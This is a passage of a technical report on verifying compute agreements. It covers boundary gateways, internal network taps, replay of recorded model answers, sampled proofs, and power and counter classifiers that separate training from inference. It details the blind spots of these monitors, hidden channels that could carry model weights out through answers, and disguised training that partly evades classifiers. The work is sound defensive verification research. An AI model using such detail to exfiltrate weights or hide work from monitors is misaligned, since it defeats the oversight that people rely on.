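The gateway could hash every frame separately, which requires the verifier to store the most hashes but makes each challenge quick to check. It could also compute a single hash for a month of traffic, but the trusted cluster would then have to redo the whole month's work to check that hash.

Cankaya and colleagues assume that a data centre with 100,000 accelerators outputs 200 million tokens a second. If each hash covers 150 frames, the verifier receives about 1.3 million hashes a second. To check 3,200 of them, the trusted cluster has to regenerate 480,000 tokens. One accelerator at the assumed rate of 2,000 tokens a second could do this in four minutes, plus the time to process the prompts. If each hash instead covered one second of the data centre's output, the same number of checks would take that accelerator ten years.

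A hash that covers more frames is more likely to include a false one. Suppose one frame in 100,000 is false and the false frames are scattered at random. About 0.15% of the 150-frame hashes then include a false frame, and 3,200 checks have a 99% chance of finding at least one. With one frame per hash, 3,200 checks would have only a 3% chance. But the cluster could make 480,000 single-frame checks by regenerating the same number of tokens as in 3,200 of the 150-frame checks, which would raise the chance to 99% again. If the false frames come in long runs, single-frame checks are more likely to find one for the same amount of computation.

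This favours short records, as Cankaya also argues, but they can be too short. To check even one token, the cluster has to process the prompt and all earlier tokens, and a verifier might guess the content of a hash that covers only a few tokens. Cankaya lists the best size as an open question. Both sides have to fix the size in advance, or the prover will not know which frames belong to which hash.

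### Links inside the cluster

Boundary traffic contains the questions and the answers, but not the work in between. A data centre usually has two further networks, one between the accelerators and their storage and one among the accelerators themselves. Cankaya estimates what it would cost to tap each of them, as a share of the cost of the data centre:

| Network | What it carries | What a tap could show | Cost |
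|---|---|---|---|
| Boundary | Prompts, answers, operators' commands | What people asked the chips to do, and which results left | about 0.01% |
| Storage | Datasets, weights, checkpoints | Which data a run used, and which models the chips loaded or saved | 0.3–0.5% |
| Between accelerators | Intermediate results, gradients | Numbers that identify individual computations | 0.2–1.5% (optical links only) |

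Tapping the internal networks can reveal hidden work whose results never leave the building. If a prover secretly trains a model on several racks, the chips in those racks have to exchange gradients, and a tap between the racks could record them. The boundary gateway would record no sign of the training until the prover tried to send something out.

Baker and colleagues propose logging a random sample of internal traffic. Devices that both sides have examined would tap the links between racks, servers or individual chips, and the verifier would check whether the logged data fit the declared work. Taps between chips would capture the most traffic. But the hardware that links chips is proprietary and often shares a package with the chip, so somebody would have to redesign it, and the verifier might need millions of taps. Taps further from the chips are easier to install but miss more of the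 traffic. Baker and colleagues think these might serve better as a supplement to replay than as proof by themselves.

In a working paper, Cankaya calls for "optical random sampling" of internal links. Splitters would copy the light without delaying the traffic, and recorders would examine only some of the links at any time. This deters a prover only if the prover cannot predict which links the recorders will examine. Optical circuit switches, which redirect light from one fibre to another, could connect the recorders to different links, so that a few recorders cover many links. Cankaya doubts that manufacturers could supply enough of these switches and is looking for alternatives that scale better.

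The two plans differ mainly in how the parties come to trust the taps and in how close the taps are to the chips. Baker and colleagues rely on both sides examining the same design, whereas Cankaya lets the verifier bring its own processors and has the prover watch their output. Cankaya also expects the links between switches to be the lowest practical level to tap in most data centres.

Taps between groups of accelerators would not record communication inside a group. A group of Google's TPUs can contain more than 9,000 chips, and Cankaya notes that an entire frontier training run could take place inside one. NVIDIA's NVL72 racks use copper cables internally, so optical splitters do not work there. A tap would have to read and resend the electrical signal, or the switch maker would have to build one in. Cankaya expects either option to take at least a year before manufacturing could start.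 As more accelerators share copper links, internal taps will miss more of the work, and the boundary and storage taps will matter more.

Hashes are also less useful inside the cluster. The prover cannot store all the traffic there, so to answer a challenge it would have to recompute the numbers exactly, which Cankaya calls speculative. If the taps stored the sampled numbers instead of hashes, a replay would only have to match them approximately, but the taps would hold some of the prover's most sensitive data.

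### What could still have happened inside

A prover could pass every challenge at the boundary, and account for everything that left to the verifier's satisfaction, while still doing hidden work inside. Cankaya and colleagues acknowledge that their gateway does not directly prevent such work and only stops the results from getting out. If answering users keeps 100,000 H100s busy for 60% of a month, the remaining time is enough for about 10²⁶ FLOP at full rated speed, ten times the run in Shavit's example. The prover could train a forbidden model in that time and keep it on drives inside the building, and the outgoing traffic would contain no sign of it.

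The prover would have trouble using such a model. If it sent the weights out through the gateway, it would have to explain a large file. If it used the model to serve customers, a replay with the declared model should give different answers. But it could keep the model until the agreement ended, or use it inside the building for work with a very small result, such as a yes-or-no answer, which takes up one bit but can be valuable. Cankaya and colleagues regard hidden work with tiny outgoing messages as the main remaining risk.

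They also argue that after enough successful checks, the verifier can conclude that the prover had neither the time nor the spare chips for hidden work. The hashes show only what crossed the boundary, so this conclusion depends on compute accounting, which is uncertain because it is unclear how efficiently the chips could have run.

Cankaya suggests timed memory challenges as additional evidence. The verifier asks a server for random pieces of the data it is supposed to hold and measures how quickly the server replies. A server that has to fetch the data from another machine should take slightly longer. The verifier could also fill a server's entire memory with random data and test it the same way, which would show that the memory held nothing else. Cankaya knows of no demonstration that a probe on the network can distinguish one server's memory from that of a neighbouring server.

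Incoming data are another weak point. The gateway hashes them, but because prompts are free text, it cannot limit what they contain, and a prover could use them to send in instructions for hidden work. Outgoing traffic also includes more than answers. Engineers log in remotely, programs transfer files, and servers send out temperature and fan-speed readings that no replay could reproduce. Cankaya and colleagues would rely on the rules of an agreement to limit such data. Nobody has published a breakdown of the traffic at the edge of an AI data centre that would show how much of it a prover could explain, and Cankaya lists this as an open question.

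### Isolation and the remaining hidden channels

This reasoning assumes that the gateway is the only way out. Every cable has to pass through it, and guards and cameras have to make sure that nobody carries out a drive or connects another line. Radio, sound and power cables can also carry signals. MIRI's *Suppressing Side Channels in an Untrusted Data Center via Retrofitted Defenses* proposes cheap enclosures, sensors, jamming and unannounced inspections, and estimates that the materials would cost less than 1% as much as the monitored cluster. Cankaya's working paper aims to hold such leaks below a few kilobits a second, which it describes as much more realistic than eliminating them.

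Some information can also escape through the gateway itself. Cankaya and colleagues estimate the worst case for a data centre with 200,000 accelerators running at full capacity:

| Hidden channel | Estimated size |
|---|---|
| The model's answers, if replay tolerates small differences | 40 megabits a second |
| Interruptions that look like hardware failures | 1 kilobit a day |
| Timing of the traffic, after normalisation | much reduced, but no figure given |

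The first channel is by far the largest and could carry a one-terabyte model out of the building in less than three days. In the research note on network taps, Cankaya gives a much lower rate of roughly 100 bits a second for a boundary whose hidden channels are under control, and says this needs testing against real traffic. At that rate the same model would take about 2,500 years to leave, although 400 MB, the text of several hundred books, could still leave in one year. The two rates differ by a factor of 400,000, so how well the gateway contains a model depends mostly on whether replay can reproduce the model's answers exactly.

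### Progress towards a working device

Cankaya and colleagues had not validated the full device in hardware when their paper appeared in 2026. They expect a small team of engineers to need a few months to build a demonstration, which could consist of one server running a model, one gateway and one server for verification. Most of the parts have precedents. The German stock exchange records its traffic with 60 programmable taps from Arista, and researchers at Rice University built an active warden from a reprogrammed network switch. The new part of the design is that it lets two rivals share a system, whereas those earlier systems each serve a single owner. The paper's Python simulation handled about 39 megabits a second, far below the 100 gigabits a second of a typical link at the edge of a data centre.

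Cankaya's later working paper reports that nobody had yet built an active warden into the circuits of an FPGA, a design that would leave an attacker no software to exploit. The paper also leaves open how the gateway should raise an alarm when the two sides' processors disagree. The engineering company Amodo Design is studying whether optical splitters leave enough light for the fastest internal links to work. MIRI's *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification* reports that Amodo also built a prototype in 2026 that limits how fast a tray of accelerators can communicate. The prototype is meant to make large training runs impractical on the monitored chips while still letting them process users' requests, and it does not record the data the chips send.

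## Replaying the recorded answers of a deployed model

When a verifier challenges one of the gateway's hashes, the prover gives the trusted cluster the prompt and answer that were hashed, and the cluster must check whether the declared model produced that answer. Running the prompt again is not enough to check this, because language models generate text partly at random, so a second run usually gives a different answer.

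The software makes its random choices with a pseudorandom generator, which turns a starting number, the seed, into a long series of numbers that look random. Anyone with the seed can compute the same series, so if the prover stores the seed with each prompt and answer, the verifier can repeat the random choices. The record also has to identify the version of the model, the program that ran it and settings such as the temperature, which controls how much chance affects each choice.

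### Predicting one token

At each step, a model gives every token in its vocabulary a score. Many programs, including the widely used vLLM, then add a random number to each score and pick the token with the highest sum. The random numbers follow a Gumbel distribution, so the program picks each token with the probability the model assigns it.

Suppose a text so far reads "The weather tomorrow will be", the temperature is 1, and only three tokens are possible:

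| Token | Model's score | Probability | Number from the seed | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| sunny | 3.0 | 48% | 0.2 | 3.2 |
| mild | 2.6 | 32% | 1.1 | 3.7 |
| wet | 2.1 | 20% | −0.4 | 1.7 |

With this seed the model has to write "mild", although "sunny" is more probable. If the recorded answer continues with "sunny", its sum is 0.5 below that of the predicted token. Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues (2025), in *DiFR*, use this gap as their measure of disagreement:

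gap = (ℓ[*p*] + *T* × *g*[*p*]) − (ℓ[*r*] + *T* × *g*[*r*]).

Here *p* is the token the verifier predicts, *r* is the recorded token, ℓ is the model's score, *g* is the number from the seed, and *T* is the temperature. If the two tokens match, the gap is zero.

An honest record can also show a gap, because the prover's and verifier's chips round differently. If the seed had given "mild" 0.61 instead of 1.1, the two highest sums would have been 3.21 and 3.20, and a tiny rounding difference in the scores could have reversed their order. Such gaps are usually small. For the language model Llama 3.1 8B, only about one honest token in a thousand had a gap above 0.15. A gap of 0.5 is therefore unusual, but a long honest answer can contain one, so the verifier has to average over many tokens.

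The verifier can feed the prompt and the recorded answer into the model together and get the scores at every position in a single pass, without generating the answer again. Each prediction is based on the recorded text, so a mismatch at one position does not affect later predictions. This is typically three to five times as fast as generating the text. One accelerator would take about a minute to process the 480,000 tokens behind 3,200 gateway hashes, compared with four minutes to regenerate them.

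### How many tokens a verdict needs

Karvonen and colleagues tested their method on Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-30B-A3B, which have roughly 8, 8 and 30 billion weights. Each model answered 2,000 prompts with up to 512 tokens. The honest runs used two types of NVIDIA GPU, the A100 and the H200, either singly or in groups of four. In the other runs, the researchers changed one thing at a time:

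- They stored the weights in 4 bits each instead of 16, which makes a model cheaper to run but slightly worse.
- They stored the model's cache, its working notes on earlier tokens, in 8 bits.
- They used the wrong seed.
- They set the temperature to 1.1 instead of 1.0.
- They simulated a bug that picked 1% of the tokens at random from the highest-scoring few.

A single matching token is weak evidence. The 4-bit version of Llama 3.1 8B still gave the predicted token 92% of the time, compared with about 99% in honest runs. Even with the wrong seed, 76% of tokens matched, because at most positions one token is far more likely than the rest.

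The table gives the results for Qwen3-30B-A3B, the hardest of the three models to check. It reports the area under the curve (AUC), which measures how well the scores separate honest batches of tokens from altered ones. An AUC of 1 means perfect separation, and 0.5 is no better than guessing. The values count only tests that wrongly flag fewer than 1% of honest batches.

| Tokens in the batch | 4-bit weights | 8-bit cache | Wrong seed | Temperature 1.1 |
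|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.79 | 0.54 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| 300 | 0.98 | 0.59 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| 1,000 | 1.00 | 0.72 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| 3,000 | 1.00 | 0.93 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| 10,000 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.50 |

The paper's summary gives a more favourable figure for 4-bit weights, an AUC above 0.999 within 300 tokens, but that figure includes tests with higher false-alarm rates. The verifier missed the changed temperature because honest runs on different GPUs varied too much. When the verifier used the same type of GPU and the same software as the prover, it detected every change within a few thousand tokens, even on this model.

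These numbers are a problem for the gateway, because a hash that covers 150 tokens does not give the verifier enough text to recognise a 4-bit model reliably. The verifier has to pool many records, which works well if the prover altered all its answers. If it altered only one answer in a thousand, the tokens from unaltered answers will hide the difference. The 96% chance of exposing such a prover with 3,200 checks therefore does not hold for changes this subtle.

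None of the deviations tested was a switch to a different model. A completely different model should be much easier to recognise than a compressed copy of the declared one. A verifier might worry more about a prover that submits a model for safety testing, trains it a little further and then deploys it. The experiments don't show how many tokens a verifier would need to detect this. The number presumably depends on how much the extra training changed the scores.

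Karvonen and colleagues also tried a test that needs no seed and measures only the probability that the declared model assigns to the recorded tokens. It needs about five to ten times as many tokens to detect compression, and a dishonest prover can easily defeat it.

### Recording what happened inside the model

The verifier can reach a verdict from far fewer tokens if the prover also records some of the model's activations, the intermediate numbers it computes on the way to its scores. A model produces thousands of activations for each token, so Karvonen and colleagues compress them. The prover multiplies the list of activations *a* by a random matrix *P* with only a few rows, which both sides generate from a shared seed, and stores the short result *Pa* as a fingerprint. The verifier replays the text, computes its own fingerprint and measures the distance between the two. This random projection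 roughly preserves distances, so activations that differ noticeably usually have different fingerprints.

On Qwen3-30B-A3B, four tokens were enough to separate the 4-bit model from honest runs almost perfectly, and 16 were enough for the 8-bit cache. If both sides use the same type of GPU, detecting the 8-bit cache with an AUC of 0.999 takes about 0.3 bytes of fingerprint per token, since the prover can skip most tokens. It takes 7.25 bytes per token if one side uses A100s and the other uses H200s.

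The fingerprint shows that the declared model processed a text, but not that it wrote the text. A person could have written the answer and run it through the model afterwards, and the fingerprints would still match. In the experiments, fingerprints were no better than guessing at detecting a wrong seed when false alarms had to stay below 1%. The verifier therefore still needs the seed to check how the answer was produced.

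### When a mismatch is innocent

In November 2025, Karvonen and colleagues checked five companies that offer Llama 3.1 8B over the internet. They set the temperature to zero, so that the model always picks the highest-scoring token and no seed is needed, and compared about 500,000 tokens from each company with the output of their own copy of the model. Groq's answers were close to those of the uncompressed model, and SiliconFlow's were consistent with the 8-bit version it advertised. The answers of Hyperbolic, Cerebras and DeepInfra differed more. For Cerebras and DeepInfra, much of the difference probably came from an older template, which added a different system prompt to each request.

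Different software can have as large an effect as compression. When the researchers ran Qwen3-30B-A3B honestly with Hugging Face's program instead of vLLM, the average gap was 0.06, slightly more than the 0.05 they measured for 4-bit weights. They left these runs out of their main results for that model. A tolerance wide enough to accept both programs would also accept a compressed model. An agreement would have to specify the template and the program as well as the model, or the two sides could end up arguing about unintended mismatches.

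### How much an answer can hide

A model's answers can carry information unrelated to the user's question. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, 2025) studies how an intruder who controls a company's servers could use this to steal the model's weights. The same reasoning applies equally to a prover that wants to send out the results of undeclared work.

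Replay limits the hidden information because it limits the prover's choice of tokens. If the verifier would accept any of *n* tokens at some position, the choice among them can carry at most log₂ *n* bits, which is zero for one token and one bit for two. Adding these limits over all positions gives an upper limit on the hidden information, whatever method the prover uses.

In the experiments, rounding left the next token undetermined at about 2% of positions. If two tokens are possible at each of these, an answer of 1,000 tokens can carry at most 20 hidden bits. Without replay, any of the 151,936 tokens in Qwen3-30B-A3B's vocabulary could appear at any position, so the same answer could carry about 17 bits per token, or 17,000 bits in total.

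The limit that Rinberg and colleagues measured is less strict than 20 bits, because their likelihood estimate is sometimes badly wrong. It gave about 0.1% of correctly chosen tokens the worst possible rating. To avoid rejecting all of these, the verifier also checks how highly the model ranked the token. It classes a poorly rated token as suspicious if the token is still among the model's top eight, and the calculation allows three bits (log₂ 8) for it.

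Rinberg and colleagues tested four models with up to 30 billion weights on 500 prompts from real conversations. For Qwen3-30B-A3B, replay reduced the information that could be hidden in answers to less than 0.5% of the maximum. If smuggling out a model's weights would otherwise take a day, it would take more than 200 days with replay. The paper gives the false alarm rate for this result as below 1% in one place and 0.01% in another. At the higher rate, a verifier could have to investigate a hundred times as many honest results.

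Cankaya and colleagues use the same result to estimate the leak from a whole data centre. Half a percent of 17 bits is a little under 0.1 bits per token, and they round it up. For 200,000 GPUs that each produce 2,000 tokens a second, this gives

0.1 × 2,000 × 200,000 = 40,000,000 bits a second, or 40 megabits a second.

The figure is a worst case, in which every GPU is busy answering prompts and the prover makes full use of every answer. But it is also extrapolated from ordinary conversations with one fairly small model to everything a frontier data centre sends out. Rinberg and colleagues leave open how much looser the limit would be for unusual prompts. They also assume that the log is complete, that nobody can predict which answers the verifier will check, and that data cannot leave the data centre any other way.

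A better tolerance would not solve the problem by itself. The data centre in this example produces 400 million tokens a second. Reducing the leak to the 100 bits a second that Cankaya hopes for at a well-controlled boundary would require replay to leave at most one choice between two tokens in every four million tokens.

### Making inference repeat exactly

The remaining choices come from nondeterminism. The order in which a chip adds numbers often depends on the batch, which is the group of requests it processes together. In a busy service, the batch depends on how many other people are using the model. Horace He and the AI company Thinking Machines Lab demonstrated this effect in 2025. According to Karvonen and colleagues, they gave Qwen3-235B the same prompt 1,000 times, always taking the highest-scoring token, and got 80 different answers. They then showed that suitable kernels can add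 numbers in the same order for any batch size. If the model, program and type of chip are also fixed, every run gives identical results.

Many services may not need special kernels. In experiments in 2025, Cankaya found that many programs and settings built for speed give results that match to the last bit, as long as the hardware, kernels and batch size stay the same. In April 2026, the Chinese company DeepSeek published deterministic kernels for its DeepSeek-V4 model, which suggests that exact repetition is possible in a large commercial service. Cankaya and colleagues describe the loss of speed as "supposedly minimal" but give no measurement, and a provider would want one before accepting such a rule.

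Fixed conditions do not guarantee identical results. Lim and Yong ran a small model on the same GPU with the same input, and 4 of 20 repetitions differed from the first run. They suspect that one of the kernels adds numbers in an order that varies between runs, but they have not identified which one.

For exact replay, the prover has to log more than the seed. Cankaya and colleagues add the composition of each batch, the kernel versions and how the prover divided the model among its chips. Unless the kernels' results don't depend on batch size, the trusted cluster may have to rebuild the whole batch to check one answer, and that batch may include other users' prompts. The cluster also needs the same type of chip, or software that reproduces the chip's rounding exactly. Researchers have built such software for the matrix units of NVIDIA's GPUs, but not yet for a whole model.

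Two proposals would also reduce the prover's choice without requiring exact arithmetic, though nobody has tested either at scale. Rinberg and colleagues suggest that when several tokens are nearly tied, the program should pick one by a fixed rule, such as alphabetical order. This would help, but the two sides could still disagree about which tokens count as tied. Cankaya and colleagues propose letting a device outside the prover's control choose the token. The prover's chip would send it the scores of about 50 candidates, and the device would add just enough noise to mask the rounding differences. They estimate that the exchange would add microseconds to a step that takes about 30 milliseconds.

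Replay also has to account for how companies run their models. Many use speculative decoding, in which a small model drafts several tokens and the large one accepts or replaces them. The verifier would then need both models and a record of how each token was produced. Karvonen and colleagues outline a method for this but have not tested it.

### Proving parts of an inference instead of replaying it

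Cryptographic proofs let a verifier check an answer without holding the weights or repeating the calculation. The prover's software produces a proof that the calculation followed agreed rules, and checking it takes much less work than producing it. Proving a whole answer is still extremely slow. Karvonen and colleagues cite a system that needs 2,646 seconds per token for a model with 7 billion weights.

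Lim and Yong reduce the work by proving only a sample of the calculation. Their method cuts an inference into pieces, roughly two for each layer of the model. The prover first commits to the numbers that pass from each piece to the next, and a random draw then decides which pieces it must prove. It must always prove the first and last pieces too, because these tie the calculation to the prompt and the answer. The draw has to come from outside so that the prover cannot influence it. Lim and Yong's software allows outside draws, but the service that would supply them does not yet exist.

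The experiments measured the computing resources that different samples required on TinyLlama, a model with 1.1 billion weights that was split into 47 pieces. The texts were at most eight tokens long.

| Pieces proved | Time to commit and prove | Time to check | Size of proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 (the ends only) | 63 seconds | 0.9 seconds | 0.08 MB |
| 7 | 277 seconds | 1.7 seconds | 1.9 MB |
| 12 | 325 seconds | 3.7 seconds | 5.3 MB |
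| 47 | 1,256 seconds | 17.7 seconds | 27 MB |

Most of the work of proving depends on the weights rather than the text, so one proof can cover several requests with little extra time for each. A proof for twelve requests took 182 seconds, compared with 99 seconds for one. But the twelve requests share a single random draw, so the verifier gets one chance to find a false piece instead of twelve.

For Llama-2-70B, running the converted model once, on a text of at most eight tokens, took 13.5 hours on ordinary processors, longer than the proof itself. Preparing the commitments to its weights took another 5.4 hours, but the prover has to do this only once per version. If a single false piece recurred in every answer, one audit of the size used in that test would have less than a 2% chance of finding it, while 160 separate audits would have a 95% chance. Most of these timings come from a single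 run, and Lim and Yong work for TrueOpen, a company that plans to use the method commercially.

Lim and Yong state that their method does not prove how much physical computation took place, even if the prover proves every piece. The proof shows only that the answer follows from the committed weights under the converted model's rules, not that the ordinary version of the model ever ran or how long any chip was busy. They also cite work showing that, if the weights are secret, a valid proof can accompany far less computation than the model's size suggests.

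Replay has a similar limitation when a verifier uses it to account for compute. A model with 70 billion weights needs about 1.4 × 10¹⁷ FLOP to generate a million tokens, by the usual estimate of two operations per weight per token. An H100 could do that in 140 seconds at its full rated speed, but would take 500 seconds at 2,000 tokens a second. The recorded answers would be the same in both cases, so the verifier cannot tell from them whether the chip had six minutes free for other work.

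## Telling training from inference by counters and power traces

Readings of a chip's power or memory use can cover the time that recorded answers don't account for. Training and inference load the hardware in different patterns over time, so the readings can show what kind of work the chip was doing even though they contain no weights, prompts or answers.

### The rhythm of each kind of work

Training repeats a cycle that starts with a forward pass, in which the model processes a batch of examples. In the backward pass, the chip works back through the layers to compute the gradients, which takes about twice as much arithmetic as the forward pass. The chips then exchange gradients so that they all make the same change (synchronisation), and the optimiser updates the weights. Inference has no backward pass or weight update. The model processes the whole prompt at once and then generates the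 answer token by token.

| Phase | Power | Memory | Traffic between chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forward pass | High | Fills with intermediate results | Some, if several chips share the model |
| Backward pass | High, for longer | Holds those results until the chip has used them | Gradients begin to move |
| Synchronisation and update | Drops | Heavy reading and writing of weights | A large burst |
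| Prompt reading | High, in short bursts | Fills with notes on the prompt | Some, if several chips share the model |
| Token generation | Lower and irregular | The chip rereads the weights at every step | Small, frequent messages |

In a large training run, power draw rises and falls in a cycle that repeats about once a second. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) uses published measurements in which the high-power phase fills 55% to 80% of each cycle and power drops by about 30% during synchronisation. A busy inference service has no such regular cycle, because requests join and leave the batch at every step.

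A single average is not enough to tell training from inference, so classifiers need to use the pattern over time. In *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, Rahman and Tajdari (2026) ran 286 kinds of non-training work on an H100 and measured how many operations the chip performed per byte it read from memory. In 35% of cases, the ratio was in the range typical of training. Prompt processing had a ratio especially close to that of training, since it is a forward pass over many tokens.

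Rahman and Tajdari also argue that the energy use of training cannot be hidden, because a forward and backward pass together take three times as much computation as a forward pass alone. But this comparison is per token, and a power reading does not show how many tokens the chip processed.

### Nine counters, read once a second

NVIDIA's GPUs report basic readings through the NVML software library. Rahman and Tajdari used nine of them: processor and memory utilisation, the amount of memory in use, power, temperature, two clock speeds, and PCIe traffic in each direction. Reading them once a second does not measurably slow the chip.

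The dataset contains 1,404 recorded runs on nine types of GPU, from a laptop card to the B200, totaling about 117 GPU-hours. Of these runs, 867 were training, 352 were inference, and 185 were other work such as physics simulations, cryptocurrency mining and video processing. A random forest, a large set of decision trees that vote, classified each 30-second window using 166 features, including average power and how regularly it rose and fell.

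The forest classified 98.2% of windows correctly. It correctly labelled 98.9% of training windows and mislabelled 3.06% of the others as training. Accuracy was almost the same with five-second windows.

Rahman and Tajdari also tested the classifier on hardware it had not seen, each time training it on eight types of GPU and testing it on the ninth. It was 100% accurate on eight of the nine types. For the B200, the paper gives 99.8% in a table and 99.4% in the text. Classifiers trained on only one type did worse, and those trained on a consumer card were often less than 50% accurate on data-centre chips. A verifier would therefore need recordings from a range of hardware. All the chips came from NVIDIA, and no run used more than eight of them.

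In each of five rounds, the researchers disguised training as other work and then retrained the classifier on the disguised runs. After retraining on a disguise, the classifier detected every run that used it. For families of disguises left out of its training, it detected 95.2% of runs on average, or 92.2% if the average includes disguises designed with knowledge of the classifier. The lowest detection rate for any of the 20 families was 42.6%. For training runs on several GPUs, the detection rate was at least 99.6%.

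Rahman and Tajdari do not include reinforcement learning in their groups of training runs. In a reinforcement learning run, some chips generate answers that help train the model. A classifier could correctly label that work as inference and still fail to detect that it was part of training.

### Why 98% accuracy can bury inspectors

Suppose a verifier monitors 10,000 chips, ten of which are secretly used for training, and classifies one window from each with the error rates Rahman and Tajdari measured.

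| What the chips are doing | Chips | Chips flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Secret training | 10 | about 10 |
| Other work | 9,990 | about 306 |

Only about 3% of the alarms are real. In general, if a share π of the chips is training, the classifier recognises a share *r* of them, and it wrongly flags a share *f* of the rest, then

share of alarms that are real = π*r* / [π*r* + (1 − π)*f*].

For half of the alarms in this example to be real, *f* would have to fall from 3.06% to about 0.1%. Accuracy hides this problem because it depends on the mix of workloads tested. Training made up 62% of the runs in Rahman and Tajdari's data. Among the 10,000 chips in this example, a classifier that never raised an alarm would be 99.9% accurate.

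With continuous monitoring, the classifier would falsely flag a chip running only honest jobs about 88 times a day, since each day contains 2,880 windows of 30 seconds. The verifier could wait to raise an alarm until the classifier flags three of five consecutive windows. If errors were independent, this would lower the chance of a false alarm from 3.06% per window to about 0.03% per group of five. But errors are unlikely to be independent, because an honest job that resembles training in one window may do so in every window.

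Raising the score needed for an alarm also reduces false alarms, but more training goes undetected. Rahman and Tajdari suggest that a regulator looking for secret training would accept more false alarms than a cloud company that does not want to accuse its customers.

### When nobody trusts the counters

The operator of the host computer can forge the counter readings, so Rahman and Tajdari's method would need hardware that protects the counters, signs their readings, and checks that nobody has replaced the monitoring software.

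Monfared and colleagues looked for signs of activity that need no trusted part in the machine. Their verifier sends the GPU a puzzle and times the answer, since a chip that is busy with other work should take longer. They designed four kinds of test:

- a search by trial and error for a number whose hash meets a condition;
- a long calculation in which each step needs the result of the one before;
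- a large matrix multiplication;
- a calculation on random data stored in the chip's memory, which should be slow if somebody has moved the data elsewhere to make room.

On an NVIDIA T4, an older data-centre GPU, the hash search took longer while the chip was also running a small language model, and longer still with a model of 7 billion weights. But search times vary randomly, following an exponential distribution whose standard deviation equals its mean, so even an average over 300 puzzles has a standard error of about 6% (1/√300). Times for the step-by-step calculation were much more predictable.

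A slow answer shows that the chip is busy, but not whether it is training. Response times could help with compute accounting, because a chip whose owner declared it idle should answer quickly. However, the puzzles use computing time and power, and Monfared and colleagues describe the results as heuristic indicators of use.

### A probe on the supply cable

The verifier can also measure the chip's electricity supply with its own instrument. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, clamped a coil around the supply cables of an NVIDIA H200. The coil picks up the magnetic field of the changing current without touching the chip. They took 10 million readings a second for five seconds at a time.

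The researchers recorded 17 language models with 4 to 21 billion weights, each during inference and three forms of training, and 25 kinds of non-AI work. They recorded each model ten times in each of these four modes, and each non-AI workload ten times, which gave 930 genuine traces. A random forest sorted traces from models it had not been trained on into training, inference and non-AI work with 97% accuracy. Always guessing "training" would have been right 55% of the time.

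Gargiulo and Kulp also report a macro-F1 of 0.955. For each class, F1 is 2*PR*/(*P* + *R*), where *P* is the share of traces assigned to the class that belong to it and *R* is the share of the class's traces that the forest correctly identified. Macro-F1 is the unweighted average of the three classes' F1 scores, so the largest class does not dominate.

The clearest sign of training was the optimiser's update, a brief period of low activity when the chip mostly waits for memory. Nearly all the useful signal was below 20 kHz. Accuracy was still 95% with only one reading in 256, so a simpler instrument might be enough.

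They also made 680 recordings of training disguised in four ways, and tested the classifier on each disguise after training it on the others. It detected at least 99% of the recordings for three disguises and 48% to 88% for the fourth, which an additional rule raised to at least 98%. The disguises slowed training by 28% to 69% on the four models for which they published the slowdown. They compare these results with an average of 98.2% for Rahman and Tajdari's counters on unseen disguises, but 98.2% is the counters' overall accuracy. The average that Rahman and Tajdari reported for unseen disguises is 95.2% or 92.2%.

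In these recordings, inference runs only processed prompts and never generated tokens, although generation is a large part of what a deployed model does. Each trace contained only one kind of work, repeated in a loop, and all the traces came from one chip.

### A second analysis of the same traces

Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, refitted the published classifier to these traces in November 2026 and got a macro-F1 of 0.891 and 91% accuracy. His results ranged from 0.845 to 0.945, and the best was slightly below the published 0.955. He used 25 features instead of 30 and a much lower sampling rate, which may explain part of the difference.

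He then applied the classifier to his own recordings from an H200, which included prompt reading and token generation. The hardened version, trained on disguised runs as well as genuine ones, marked every window of prompt reading as training, but no windows of token generation. The version trained without disguised examples marked 2.4% of prompt reading as training, but completely missed one disguised training run that the hardened version caught.

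This is surprising because Gargiulo and Kulp had used prompt reading as the inference on which they trained their classifier. The evidence is limited to one run of about 14 minutes, with a model of 168 million weights and a refitted classifier that had already fallen short on the original data. But it shows how making a classifier better at detecting disguised workloads can make it worse at recognising honest ones. Some companies dedicate whole groups of servers to prompt reading. If a classifier flagged those servers in every window, waiting for repeated flags would not prevent the false alarms.

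Kimpson instead proposes learning what the declared work looks like and flagging anything that doesn't match. The verifier records readings while the prover's own chip runs the permitted work, then fits an isolation forest to them. This program separates readings by random splits and flags those that take unusually few splits to separate from the rest. It needs no examples of training workloads.

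On 23.4 hours of recordings, this method flagged at least 99.9% of training windows, including disguised ones. As a continuous monitor, it detected all 188 episodes of hidden training, typically three seconds after they began. It raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work, but the chip was idle for 8.35 of those hours. The rest was less than half an hour of token generation, which produced no false alarms but was too short to rule out a true rate of up to 6.3 false alarms an hour.

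An alarm from this monitor means only that the work was undeclared. The monitor flagged harmless non-AI work almost continuously, so the agreement would have to require the prover to declare every kind of job. With a reference recorded on a single day, it also flagged 29% of the same work on other days. Worse, some faulty references make the monitor miss training. Kimpson therefore wants verifiers to witness the recording of the reference, repeat it over several days, and regularly test the monitor with work they know to be training.

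### One meter for a whole facility

Putting a probe on every chip would require access to every server, whereas a meter on a building's power input could monitor thousands of chips at once. Other jobs partly hide a training run's power cycle in the building's total, and the cycle speeds up or slows down as chips overheat or wait for each other. Kimpson and colleagues adapted a method from sonar and gravitational-wave research to track this changing cycle.

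They divide five minutes of readings into 36 overlapping frames of 16 seconds. In each frame, they measure how strongly each of 23 frequencies between 0.3 and 1.7 cycles a second stands out. A path chooses one frequency per frame, and its score is

*V* = (1/36) × [Σ *L*(*k*ⱼ, *j*) − Σ |*k*ⱼ − *k*ⱼ₋₁|].

Here *k*ⱼ is the position of the chosen frequency in the list of 23, and *L* is the logarithm of its strength relative to the median in frame *j*. A path's score rises when it stays on a strong rhythm and falls by one point for each step to a neighbouring frequency. The program finds the path with the highest score and raises an alarm if that score is above a threshold.

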